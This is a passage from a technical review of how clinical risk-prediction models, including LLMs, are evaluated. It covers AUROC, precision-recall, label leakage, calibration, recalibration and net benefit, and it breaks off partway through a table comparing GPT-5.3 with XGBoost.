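Here t is set to the predicted probability of each patient with the event in turn, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at that threshold, and flagged(t) is the share of all patients with predicted probabilities above t. Few patients are above a high threshold, so dividing by flagged(t) gives more weight to errors near the top of the list.

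For example, suppose six patients, ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk, survived, died, survived, died, survived and survived. The AUROC is 0.625 and average precision is 0.50. Swapping the top two patients raises both to 0.75. Swapping the third and fourth instead raises the AUROC to 0.75 as well, but average precision only to 0.58.

Whether errors at the top deserve this extra weight depends on what the hospital will do with the list, not on how rare the event is. If missing a death is much worse than a false alarm, the errors that matter most are low rankings for patients who die, and the precision-recall area gives these little weight. If a team can visit only ten patients a day, the top of the list matters most.

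McDermott and colleagues also found that choosing models by precision-recall area can be unfair to groups with fewer events. Patients from a group with more events tend to rank higher, so this measure favours improvements in that group. In simulations with two groups, with event rates of 5% and 1%, choosing by precision-recall area favoured the 5% group. In the more realistic version, it made the ranking worse within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. On real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar event rates and clearer where the rates differed more.

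In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when events are rare. They think people who do so confuse the rarity of events with the seriousness of errors. They object that the area under the precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation and does not directly count true negatives, who in medicine are often people spared an unnecessary treatment. They recommend reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in patients with and without the event.

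These replies refute the general claim that rare events require the area under the precision-recall curve. The worry about false alarms is still justified, but a hospital can address it more directly by reporting the positive predictive value at the threshold it plans to use. If staff can review only a fixed number of patients, the event rate among the patients they would review is more useful. Turtel and colleagues report that among the tenth of cases their outcome-trained model ranked as highest risk, events were 3.07 times as common as overall, up from 2.34 times before training.

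### From a high AUROC to use in care

Papers and vendors often move from a high AUROC to the conclusion that a model is ready for patients. Written out in full, the argument needs these premises:

1. The model has a high AUROC in a test with enough events to measure it.
2. The test patients were as hard to rank as the patients for whom the hospital will use the model.
3. The model saw only information that will exist at the moment of prediction.
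4. A model that ranks patients well also gives them usable probabilities.
5. Acting on those probabilities does more good than harm.

A model that ranks patients well does not necessarily give usable probabilities. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes well-calibrated probabilities 100 times too low. A particular model may still be useful for clinical decisions, but no AUROC can establish that, because AUROC ignores how harmful different misclassifications are. Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a model counts as useful above a certain AUROC. Judging a model by its AUROC also relies on factual assumptions about the test itself, which often turn out to be false.

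Adding easier patients to a test can raise a model's AUROC even if the model is no better with the difficult ones. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.70 among patients whose outcome is hard to predict. Researchers then double the number of survivors by adding people who are plainly well, and the model ranks all of them as lower risk than every patient who died. AUROC compares pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Half of these pairs still average 0.70 and the other half score 1, so the AUROC rises to 0.85.

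Real studies can make a task easier in similar ways. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) tested whether models could tell two types of acute leukaemia apart. They first dropped 187 patients with missing values and 356 with a measurement recorded as zero, then removed patients with a third type to get a yes-or-no question. A doctor seeing a new patient has to consider all three types, often with an incomplete record.

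A model can reach a high AUROC by using information recorded after the event it predicts, a problem called label leakage. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such a model. It predicted death in hospital in MIMIC-IV from diagnosis codes alone. Coders finalise these only after the patient has left or died, so no hospital could use the model. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the codes that most raised the predicted risk included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The best model in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* reached 0.803 from vital signs in the first 24 hours. It covered only intensive-care patients and had less information of every kind, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

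Leakage can also be hard to spot. A code for a minor eye injury was among the 20 most important in one of Ramadan and colleagues' models, perhaps because clinicians record such details only when a patient is stable. Leakage is also common. Of 92 published models that used MIMIC data to predict something within the same hospital stay, 37 used that stay's diagnosis codes, despite a warning in the database's documentation. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to choose the moment of prediction first and then include only data the record system had stored by that time. A present-on-admission flag is not enough, because coders add it afterwards.

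LLMs are especially prone to this problem because they can read whole documents. An earlier version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues presented results from discharge summaries as mortality prediction, with an AUROC of 0.976 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.915 for GatorTron. The published version uses first-day notes from other patients, and the lead there is less than half as large. Their task on structured records, where GPT-4o reached 0.860, has a related weakness. The model predicts at discharge from measurements taken over the whole stay, so the result does not show that it could predict death early enough for anyone to act.

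**Test data in pretraining.** An LLM's training data may include the test patients' records, or publications about them, which can inflate its AUROC. Outsiders usually cannot check this, because few developers disclose their training data. MedJev's AUROC of 0.926 may be too high for this reason, because Lee and colleagues adapted it on notes from the same database as the test patients. Bigan and Dufour reduced the risk by using only datasets published after their LLMs' knowledge cutoffs.

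### LLMs against models trained on local patients

The best-known unfavourable result comes from Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and whether emergency patients in MIMIC-IV would move to intensive care within 24 hours. They used 1,500 patients for each question. In some runs, the prompt also included five earlier patients and their outcomes, chosen where possible for their similarity to the patient being assessed. They used gradient-boosted trees as the supervised baseline.

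| AUROC | Discharge (Vanderbilt) | Intensive care (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.517 |
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | 0.512 | 0.608 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.638 | 0.610 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.894 |

The published confidence intervals are too narrow. The interval for GPT-4's AUROC of 0.629 is 0.625 to 0.634, but a sample of 1,500 patients should give an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.66 or wider. Even so, the trees' lead is far too large to be due to chance.

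Some of that lead comes from the set-up. The Vanderbilt data were a few demographic and administrative details and 15 items from the audit log, which records how staff use the chart. Medical knowledge helps little with such items, but a model trained at Vanderbilt can learn what they mean there. The researchers also entered missing numbers as −1, which tree-based models can learn to recognise but an LLM may mistake for a measurement. They asked the LLMs for a prediction and its "likelihood of correctness", which measures confidence in the prediction and has to be converted before it can be used to rank patients by risk. The article does not explain the conversion.

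Newer models do better on structured records but still trail baselines trained on plenty of data. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.813 for predicting death in hospital, against 0.943 for AdaCare, a neural network built for health records, and 0.657 for readmission within 30 days, against 0.825 for the best trained network. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's precision-recall area was 7 points below a specialised network's on one dataset and 47 points below on another. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports that recent LLMs generally trail a standard survival model and identifies ranking as a weakness. There are exceptions, such as Matsumoto's (2026) study of brain haemorrhage, in which GPT-5 matched a conventional model at 0.85.

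More reasoning or more data does not reliably close the gap. In *GLoC-EHR*, asking two open LLMs to reason step by step lowered their AUROC further. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 both the structured record and the discharge summary, its AUROC for predicting death was 0.920, compared with 0.976 when it had the summary alone.

The comparison changes when a hospital has very few labelled patients, for example with a rare disease. Bigan and Dufour included data from 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes in the prompts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and trained conventional models on the same patients. The models predicted death within 30 days from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the type of leukaemia. They ran each test on 400 other patients and repeated it with nine different training sets.

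With 10 patients as examples, the LLMs reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, about the same as the conventional models reached with 50. The LLMs' lead over the conventional models was statistically significant with 10 and 20 patients for sepsis and stomach cancer, and with 10 for leukaemia. The LLMs' results also depended much less on which patients were in the training set.

The LLMs' advantage came from medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the measurements with codes and rescaled the values, the LLMs did no better than the conventional models. The study did not test the LLMs without the ten example patients, so it does not show how much those examples added to the LLMs' prior knowledge.

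Both researchers own shares in TinyPred, which develops predictive models, so they have a financial interest in the result. Zhu and colleagues' data only partly support that result. GPT-4o outperformed conventional models trained on ten MIMIC-IV patients, but the test included only 17 deaths. On records of Covid-19 patients from a hospital in Wuhan, gradient-boosted trees trained on ten patients reached an AUROC of 0.994, which left almost no room for an LLM to do better.

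A hospital with only 20 labelled patients could prompt an LLM within minutes, but it would have no reliable way to find out how well the model ranks its own patients. Bigan and Dufour could measure performance because they had 400 more patients with known outcomes for each test. They acknowledge that with 20 patients in total, it would be nearly impossible to set any aside for testing.

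## Calibration: whether predicted risks match observed rates

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk have the event. Doctors need calibrated probabilities, not just a ranking of patients by risk, when they tell a family that the risk of death is 30% or operate only above a certain risk.

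### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Each is stricter than the one before.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the prevalence. The usual measure is the observed-to-expected ratio:

O:E = number of events / sum of all predicted probabilities

The sum of the patients' predicted risks is the expected number of events. For ten patients with a 20% risk each, it is two. The observed number of events divided by the expected number is above 1 if the model underestimates risk and below 1 if it overestimates it. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model from the previous section, had a ratio of 1.23, because its predicted risks added up to about 353 malignant tumours and the women had 434.

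The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error as a shift in log-odds. A statistician finds it by fitting this equation to the patients' outcomes, where p is the predicted probability and a is the intercept:

log-odds(event) = a + log-odds(p)

The ideal value is 0. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which turns a predicted 10% into about 20%.

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. The equation now includes a multiplier b, the calibration slope:

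log-odds(event) = a + b × log-odds(p)

The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, 81% of patients with a predicted risk of 95% have the event, and so do 19% of patients with a predicted risk of 5%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so its risks had about the right spread, although they were too low overall.

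A model can pass both checks and still be wrong in places, for example by overestimating middling risks and underestimating the rest. Moderate calibration rules this out by requiring that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the share who have the event equals that risk. Analysts check it with a calibration plot, which shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed event rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. To estimate the observed rates, analysts either sort patients into five or ten groups by predicted risk or fit a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues consider this plot, with confidence intervals, the main tool for judging calibration. They call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older significance test, outdated. The test can miss serious errors in a small sample and flag trivial ones in a large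 sample, and it does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to match the observed event rate for every combination of patient characteristics in the model. No one can achieve this in practice, because the model would have to be entirely correct. Checking calibration within a few chosen patient groups is a realistic step toward it.

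### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Studies of LLMs mostly report expected calibration error (ECE), which condenses the plot into one number. The analyst sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |average predicted risk − observed rate|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each prediction and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

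Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. Here is an invented group of 100 patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths | Observed rate | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 4 | 5% | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.08, so predicted and observed rates differ by 8 percentage points on average. The Brier score is (4 × 0.9² + 76 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.4² + 12 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.096. If the model had predicted 5% and 40% instead, the ECE would be 0 but the Brier score would only fall to 0.086, because patients who died would still have the same predicted risk as survivors in their group. The Brier score therefore reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

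The Brier score also depends on prevalence. Predicting the average risk for every patient gives a score of 0.25 if half of them have the event and 0.09 if a tenth do. To compare groups with different event rates, analysts can use the scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the score from predicting the average risk for everyone. In the example, the scaled score is 0.09 for the original predictions and 0.19 for the corrected ones.

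The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 50 patients have a predicted risk of 12% and 10 of them die, while another 50 have a predicted risk of 18% and 5 of them die. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 patients fall between 10% and 20%. The average prediction and the death rate are both 15%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.08.

Small samples push the ECE up. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 patients a 20% risk, the observed rate will differ from 20% by about 6 percentage points on average, by chance. With 2,500 patients, the average difference is about 0.6 points. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) allows for this in testing a small LLM fine-tuned to classify the results of clinical trials. Li simulated 5,000 test sets of 1,218 questions each, in which the model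 was perfectly calibrated. The ECE was above 0.018 in 5% of them. The model's actual ECE was 0.017, so the test gave no sign of miscalibration.

For questions with several possible answers, researchers usually compute ECE from the probability the model gives its chosen answer and the share of chosen answers that are correct. ECE then measures how well the model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy, not how well predicted event probabilities match observed rates.

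### MedJev: 312 expected deaths, 26 actual ones

The study of MedJev by Lee and colleagues shows that a model can be fairly well calibrated even when it is often wrong. On three sets of exam questions and case vignettes, MedJev got 73% to 80% of the answers right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.03 and 0.06. On harder cases from published reports, it got 56% right, and its ECE was 0.07.

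The same model then used each patient's record as of 24 hours after admission to estimate the risk of death in hospital. Its average prediction was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died, an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.08, despite the AUROC of 0.926.

The ECE was 0.286, exactly the difference between 31.2% and 2.6%. The two can be equal only if the model doesn't underestimate risk in any bin, so MedJev's predicted risks were too high for low-risk and high-risk patients alike.

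| Outcome | Observed rate | ECE, MedJev without local labels | ECE, MedJev after recalibration | ECE, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours | 44.9% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

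Before recalibration, the error falls steadily as the event becomes more common. One would expect this from a model whose probabilities start near 50% regardless of the local rate, although five outcomes from one hospital are weak evidence. MedJev's general training in giving probabilities helped somewhat. Qwen3.5-9B, the LLM its developers started from, had an ECE of 0.43 for death in hospital.

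Lee and colleagues may have trained MedJev on the test patients' notes. They adapted the model on MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of clinical notes, and do not mention excluding those patients. They report only that no patient was in both the training and the test data for the prediction tasks. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-Note* (2023) describes the collection as notes on patients in MIMIC-IV, the database that also supplied the test patients. Elgedawy, Srinivasan and Danciu (2024), in a registry entry with the same title, count 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients. The mortality task covers 148,256 patients, so many of the test patients probably have a summary in the collection.

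Such an overlap could have inflated the AUROC, but it does not explain the poor calibration. If anything, it makes the poor calibration more surprising, because MedJev greatly overestimated how many of the hospital's patients die even after training on the hospital's own notes.

### Why medical knowledge does not supply the event rate

A patient's risk depends on the findings and on how common the event is among the patients in question. Bayes' rule separates the two:

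odds of death given the findings = odds of death in this population × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the findings are among patients who die than among patients who survive. Suppose it is 5. On general wards where 2.6% of patients die, a patient with the findings has odds of dying of 0.027 × 5 = 0.13, a risk of 12%. In an intensive-care unit where 20% die, the odds are 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, a risk of 56%.

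An LLM can learn from textbooks and articles roughly how much a high lactate level or low blood pressure raises a patient's risk, which is enough to rank patients. But the baseline risk at a particular hospital depends on which patients it admits and how well it treats them. Neither the medical literature nor a single patient's record contains this information.

Exam questions don't test whether MedJev gets an unusual event rate wrong. In the exam with five options, each letter was the correct answer to between 16% and 22% of the questions, close to an even 20%.

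Gao and colleagues make a similar point about the models in the ViSTA study, whose answer probabilities had not been fitted to clinical outcomes or their prevalence. They asked three sizes of Qwen3.5 to predict death in hospital from the same patients' measurements, written out as text. The ECE was 0.57 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.13 for the 4-billion model and 0.45 for the 9-billion model. Calibration did not consistently improve with size, even though larger models know more medicine.

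### A low calibration error can be worthless

Anyone who knows the event rate can get a near-perfect ECE by predicting that rate for every patient. Li trained gradient-boosted trees alongside the LLM to predict whether patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days, later or not at all. The test covered 6,998 hospital stays. Li's baseline is an example of predicting the same rates for everyone, since it gave every patient the frequencies of the three outcomes in the training data.

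| | ECE | AUROC, readmission within 30 days | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies for everyone | 0.0017 | 0.500 | 0.886 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.0066 | 0.662 | 0.828 |

The baseline had the lower calibration error even though it could not tell any patient from another. Log loss, the negative of the log score introduced earlier, correctly ranked the trees as better.

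LLMs can also have a low ECE when their predictions are poor. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Pythia-2.8B, an old and small model, had the lowest ECE on the four-option exam, about 0.01. It answered only 27% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%, so it could be well calibrated by giving its answers a probability of about a quarter. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, when it read charts of the patients' measurements, had an ECE of 0.038 for acute kidney injury, slightly better than the 0.044 of the version they trained on outcomes. But the trained version had a better Brier score (0.140 against 0.159) and a much higher AUROC (0.744 against 0.625). The untrained model's low ECE for kidney injury was probably luck, because its ECE for death in hospital, also on charts, was 0.39.

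ECE is only informative alongside a measure of discrimination. The Brier score and log loss are safer for comparing models on the same patients because they reflect both calibration and discrimination, but neither shows which of these caused a poor score.

### Repairing the probabilities

Recalibration uses local labelled cases to adjust a model's probabilities without changing the model. Platt scaling, which statisticians call logistic recalibration, uses the equation for the calibration slope. The analyst estimates the equation's coefficients, a and b, from local outcomes and replaces each predicted probability with the one the equation gives.

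For example, a = −2.83 and b = 1 would turn MedJev's average prediction of 31.2% into 2.6%. A prediction of 50% would become 6%, and one of 86% would become 27%. The order of the patients stays the same as long as b is positive, so Platt scaling cannot improve the AUROC. It can correct risks that are too high, too low, too extreme or not extreme enough, but it can't correct bends in the calibration plot that its two parameters do not capture.

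Temperature scaling fits a single parameter, the temperature introduced earlier, to labelled cases. It can't correct a wrong event rate, because with two options a probability of 50% always stays at 50%. Lowering MedJev's temperature to a third would cut a 31% risk to 9% but raise an 86% risk to 99.6%. This may partly explain why temperature scaling helped MedJev only moderately on a task with six possible outcomes of an emergency visit. Its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.08, compared with 0.03 for XGBoost.

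Temperature scaling works better when the model has already learned the frequencies of the classes. Li's trial classifier was trained on more than 5,000 labelled questions and was only slightly overconfident. A temperature of 1.34 reduced its ECE from 0.037 to 0.017. Li also tried three methods with more parameters, using 654 labelled questions, and all did slightly worse.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction never means a lower risk. It sorts patients by predicted probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed rate falls as the prediction rises. If four successive groups of equal size have death rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 20%, the middle two merge and the corrected risks are 2%, 5%, 5% and 20%. This can straighten a calibration plot of almost any rising shape. It can't correct the order if patients are ranked wrongly, and merging creates ties, which can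 change the AUROC slightly.

### How many labelled patients recalibration needs

Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce MedJev's ECE for death in hospital from 0.286 to 0.007. In their abstract, they mention this result together with 50 to 200 labelled examples. But in their detailed results, the ECE was about 0.03 with 50 examples, and with 200 it ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the outcomes. Reaching 0.007 therefore evidently took more than 200 labelled examples.

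Recalibration with 50 labels achieved an ECE no better than a hospital would get by giving every patient a risk of zero, which is 0.026, the death rate itself. Only about 2% of admissions ended in death, so 50 random patients include one death on average, and about a third of such samples include none. Recalibration removed the gross overestimate, but one death is not enough to estimate how steeply the risk should rise from the safest patients to the sickest.

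As with AUROC, the precision of a calibration estimate depends mainly on the number of events. A random sample of 200 patients would contain about four deaths, and a hospital that observed four could conclude only that its true death rate was between 0.5% and 5%. To estimate a death rate of 2.6% to within one percentage point, it would need about 1,000 patients. To estimate an emergency department admission rate of 38% to within five percentage points, it would need about 360.

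Isotonic regression needs more data because it estimates a separate rate for each step of its curve. Estimating a rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 450 patients for a single step, so a curve with several steps takes thousands.

A hospital that already knows its overall death rate can recalibrate a model with fewer labels. It can run the model on a large group of recent patients and shift all the log-odds by the same amount until the average prediction equals that rate. It then needs patients with known individual outcomes only to estimate the slope.

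With equal numbers of labels, an LLM and a conventional model are similarly calibrated. XGBoost, trained on at most 1,000 local patients, had an ECE of 0.014 for death in hospital, compared with 0.007 for the recalibrated MedJev. Lee and colleagues list the small number of deaths as a limitation. If 26 of 1,000 test patients die, for example, the true rate could be between about 1.8% and 3.8%, so a difference of 0.007 is weak evidence that MedJev is better calibrated.

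### Why a correction does not last

A calibration correction is specific to the patients, treatments and model version that produced the data used to fit it. Lee and colleagues found that a correction did not transfer reliably even between sets of questions. A temperature they fitted on one exam raised MedJev's ECE on the published case reports from 0.07 to 0.11.

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, describe a system in which an LLM extracts values such as temperature and white cell count from a note about a child with suspected appendicitis, and XGBoost turns these values into a risk. They trained XGBoost on 580 children in Regensburg, Germany, then tested the system on 202 others from the same hospital and, to see how it performed elsewhere, on 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. An LLM wrote the notes from tables of the children's data, which probably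 made the extraction easier than it would be with real notes.

| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Children with appendicitis | 43% | 76% |
| AUROC | 0.982 | 0.804 |
| Calibration intercept (ideal: 0) | −2.94 | −0.06 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| ECE | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| Brier score | 0.118 | 0.150 |

The system overestimated risk considerably at the hospital where XGBoost had been trained, and Bateni and Abdolali do not establish why. In Düsseldorf the intercept was almost ideal and the ECE was lower, but appendicitis was much more common there, which probably offset a tendency to overestimate. The slope of 0.51 means that the predictions were about twice as spread out in log-odds as the outcomes justified. Children with very low predicted risks therefore had appendicitis more often than the system predicted. The scaled Brier score, which allows for the different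 prevalence, falls from 0.52 in Regensburg to 0.17 in Düsseldorf.

If Düsseldorf had adopted the system with a correction fitted in Regensburg, a predicted risk of 90% would have become less than 40%. The uncorrected predictions were about right on average in Düsseldorf, so the corrected ones would have been far too low. Doctors could then miss appendicitis, which can lead to a perforated bowel and sepsis.

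Bateni and Abdolali also recalibrated the system separately at each hospital, which reduced the ECE to 0.039 and 0.026. They fitted and tested each correction on the same children, so these figures are probably too low. The AUROC in Düsseldorf remained 0.804.

A correction can stop working within a single hospital too. If a new treatment halves deaths among patients with the same findings, a model that was well calibrated before will predict twice as many deaths as occur. A new referral agreement can also upset calibration by bringing in sicker patients. With an LLM, a change of model or input format can make the correction wrong even if the patients stay the same. In the ViSTA study, the ECE of the 9-billion-parameter model for death in hospital was 0.45 when it read the measurements as text and 0.73 when it read them as charts, so a correction for one format would be wrong for the other.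 A hospital that recalibrates an LLM therefore has to record the exact model version and prompt, recalibrate again when either changes, and keep checking predictions against outcomes.

### Calibration within groups of patients

A model can have a perfect overall calibration plot and still misestimate the risk for every group of patients. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them die. If 64 of the deaths are among the 800 patients who speak the local language, their death rate is 8%, while the rate among the other 200 is 18%. The model therefore overestimates the risk for patients who speak the local language and underestimates it by almost half for those who don't.

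None of the three recalibration methods can correct this if the hospital fits a single correction for everyone, because patients with the same predicted risk always receive the same corrected risk. The hospital would need a separate correction for each group, or a model with information that explains the difference between groups.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend separate calibration plots for important groups, partly as a check on fairness, and draw them for ADNEX by menopausal status. None of the LLM studies discussed here does this. Lee and colleagues report calibration only for all patients together, although MedJev's input for hospital patients includes race, insurance, language and marital status. Bateni and Abdolali list the missing subgroup analysis as a limitation. Studies often omit calibration altogether. Li cites a systematic review of clinical language models with up to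 4 billion parameters in which none of the 11 eligible studies reported a calibration error.

Li comes closest by checking calibration for each answer rather than for groups of patients. A model that answered yes, no or maybe to questions about medical research had an overall ECE of 0.04. For the answer "no", its slope was 1.19, with an interval of 1.03 to 1.43, so those probabilities were not extreme enough. The slopes for the other two answers showed no clear error.

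Checking calibration in a subgroup takes longer when the outcome is rare. If a group makes up a tenth of a hospital's admissions and 2.6% of patients in that group die, the hospital needs about 38,000 admissions to observe 100 deaths in the group.

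## Decision thresholds and net benefit

To decide whether to operate on a patient with a 12% risk, a doctor needs a decision threshold, even if that risk is perfectly calibrated. The threshold is the probability at or above which a patient gets the intervention, which may be surgery, a drug, another test or closer monitoring. Choosing a threshold means judging how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody states that judgement.

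### The harm ratio behind a threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who does not. If the patient has the disease with probability p, treatment does more good than harm on average when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold t from the point where the two are equal:

t / (1 − t) = H / B, which gives t = H / (H + B)

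At a threshold of 10%, H / B is 1/9. A doctor who acts at 10% therefore accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive.

For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the usual 10% threshold for more extensive surgery implies accepting up to nine unnecessary operations to find one cancer. Van Calster and colleagues report that, in discussions with clinicians from different countries, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers).

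A threshold can also come from estimates of harm. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) roughly estimated that 95% of women with a missed cancer would die or suffer severe complications, compared with 15% of those with a detected cancer and 5% of those who had surgery for a benign tumour. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the risk by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, an unnecessary operation raises it by 5, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

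The better a treatment works, the lower its threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a hypothetical drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, its benefit equals its harm for a patient with a 10% risk of heart attack, so the threshold is 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

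### Calculating net benefit

Net benefit uses the harm ratio to put true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives at the threshold t, and n is the number of patients. In the test described earlier, ADNEX put 578 of the 894 women at or above 10%. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not:

414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

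Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so using ADNEX was as good as finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no unnecessary extensive operations.

A model should also have a higher net benefit than treating nobody or treating everybody. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody finds all 434 cancers but leads to 460 unnecessary operations, for a net benefit of 0.428. ADNEX's net benefit is 0.014 higher, a difference that is easier to judge as operations avoided. ADNEX spared 296 women with benign tumours the extensive operation but missed 20 cancers. Each missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary operations, so the net reduction is 296 − 180 = 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 per 100 women.

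A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. Changing the threshold changes both which patients are flagged and how much weight false positives get. "Treat none" is a flat line at zero, while "treat all" equals the prevalence at a threshold of zero and falls to zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A model is worth considering where its curve lies above both lines, as ADNEX's does at thresholds from 5% to 40%.

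*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains this more simply. A model beats treating nobody when the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody when the event rate among unflagged patients is below it. In the first section's invented cohort, 47% of flagged patients and 2.4% of the others died, so acting on the flags is better than both defaults for any intervention with a threshold between 2.4% and 47%. Treating everyone is better at lower thresholds, such as 1%, and treating no one is better at higher ones, such as 60%.

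### Why accuracy, F1 and the Youden index mislead

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation. In the data Wynants and colleagues used, where 41% of women had cancer, ADNEX made the fewest errors at a threshold of 31%, about 138 per 1,000 women, compared with 238 at a threshold of 6%. But by their estimates of harm, about 105 per 1,000 women would die or suffer severe complications at the 31% threshold, compared with 80 at 6%.

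The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and researchers often choose the threshold that maximises it. The weight it gives each error depends on how common the event is, not on the treatment or its side effects. If 20 of 1,000 patients die, missing one death lowers sensitivity by 1/20 and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/980, so a missed death counts as much as 49 false alarms. If half the patients die, the two errors count equally.

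The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of missed cases. It leaves out true negatives, which in the ADNEX test were the 296 women whom the model correctly spared extensive surgery. F1 also depends on which outcome the analyst calls positive. With the same decisions, ADNEX scores 0.82 for detecting cancer and 0.76 for detecting benign tumours.

All three measures can fall when a model improves. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, whose risks had been too low, and kept the 10% threshold:

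| At a threshold of 10% | Before recalibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Youden index | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The corrected model found about 13 more cancers but led to about 105 more unnecessary operations, a net increase of about 92 errors. If finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations, the 13 cancers are worth 117, so the correction was a slight improvement.

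### GPT-5.3 and XGBoost on the same 435 patients

An LLM's probabilities can shift so much with the prompt that a fixed threshold flags very different numbers of patients. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with spontaneous intracerebral haemorrhage, a stroke caused by bleeding inside the brain. They had already trained XGBoost on 1,016 patients from three hospitals, using 18 items recorded at admission, such as pupil reactions, level of consciousness and use of drugs to support blood pressure. The test covered 435 other patients from the same hospitals, of whom 86 (19.7%) died in hospital.

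Kuo and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model, the same 18 items and asked for each patient's probability of death. They used four prompts: a plain one, one that gave example patients, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that did both. The net benefits below are calculated from their sensitivities and specificities.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Net benefit at 0.5 | "Balanced" threshold |
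|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.58 | 0.95 | +0.08 | 0.16 |
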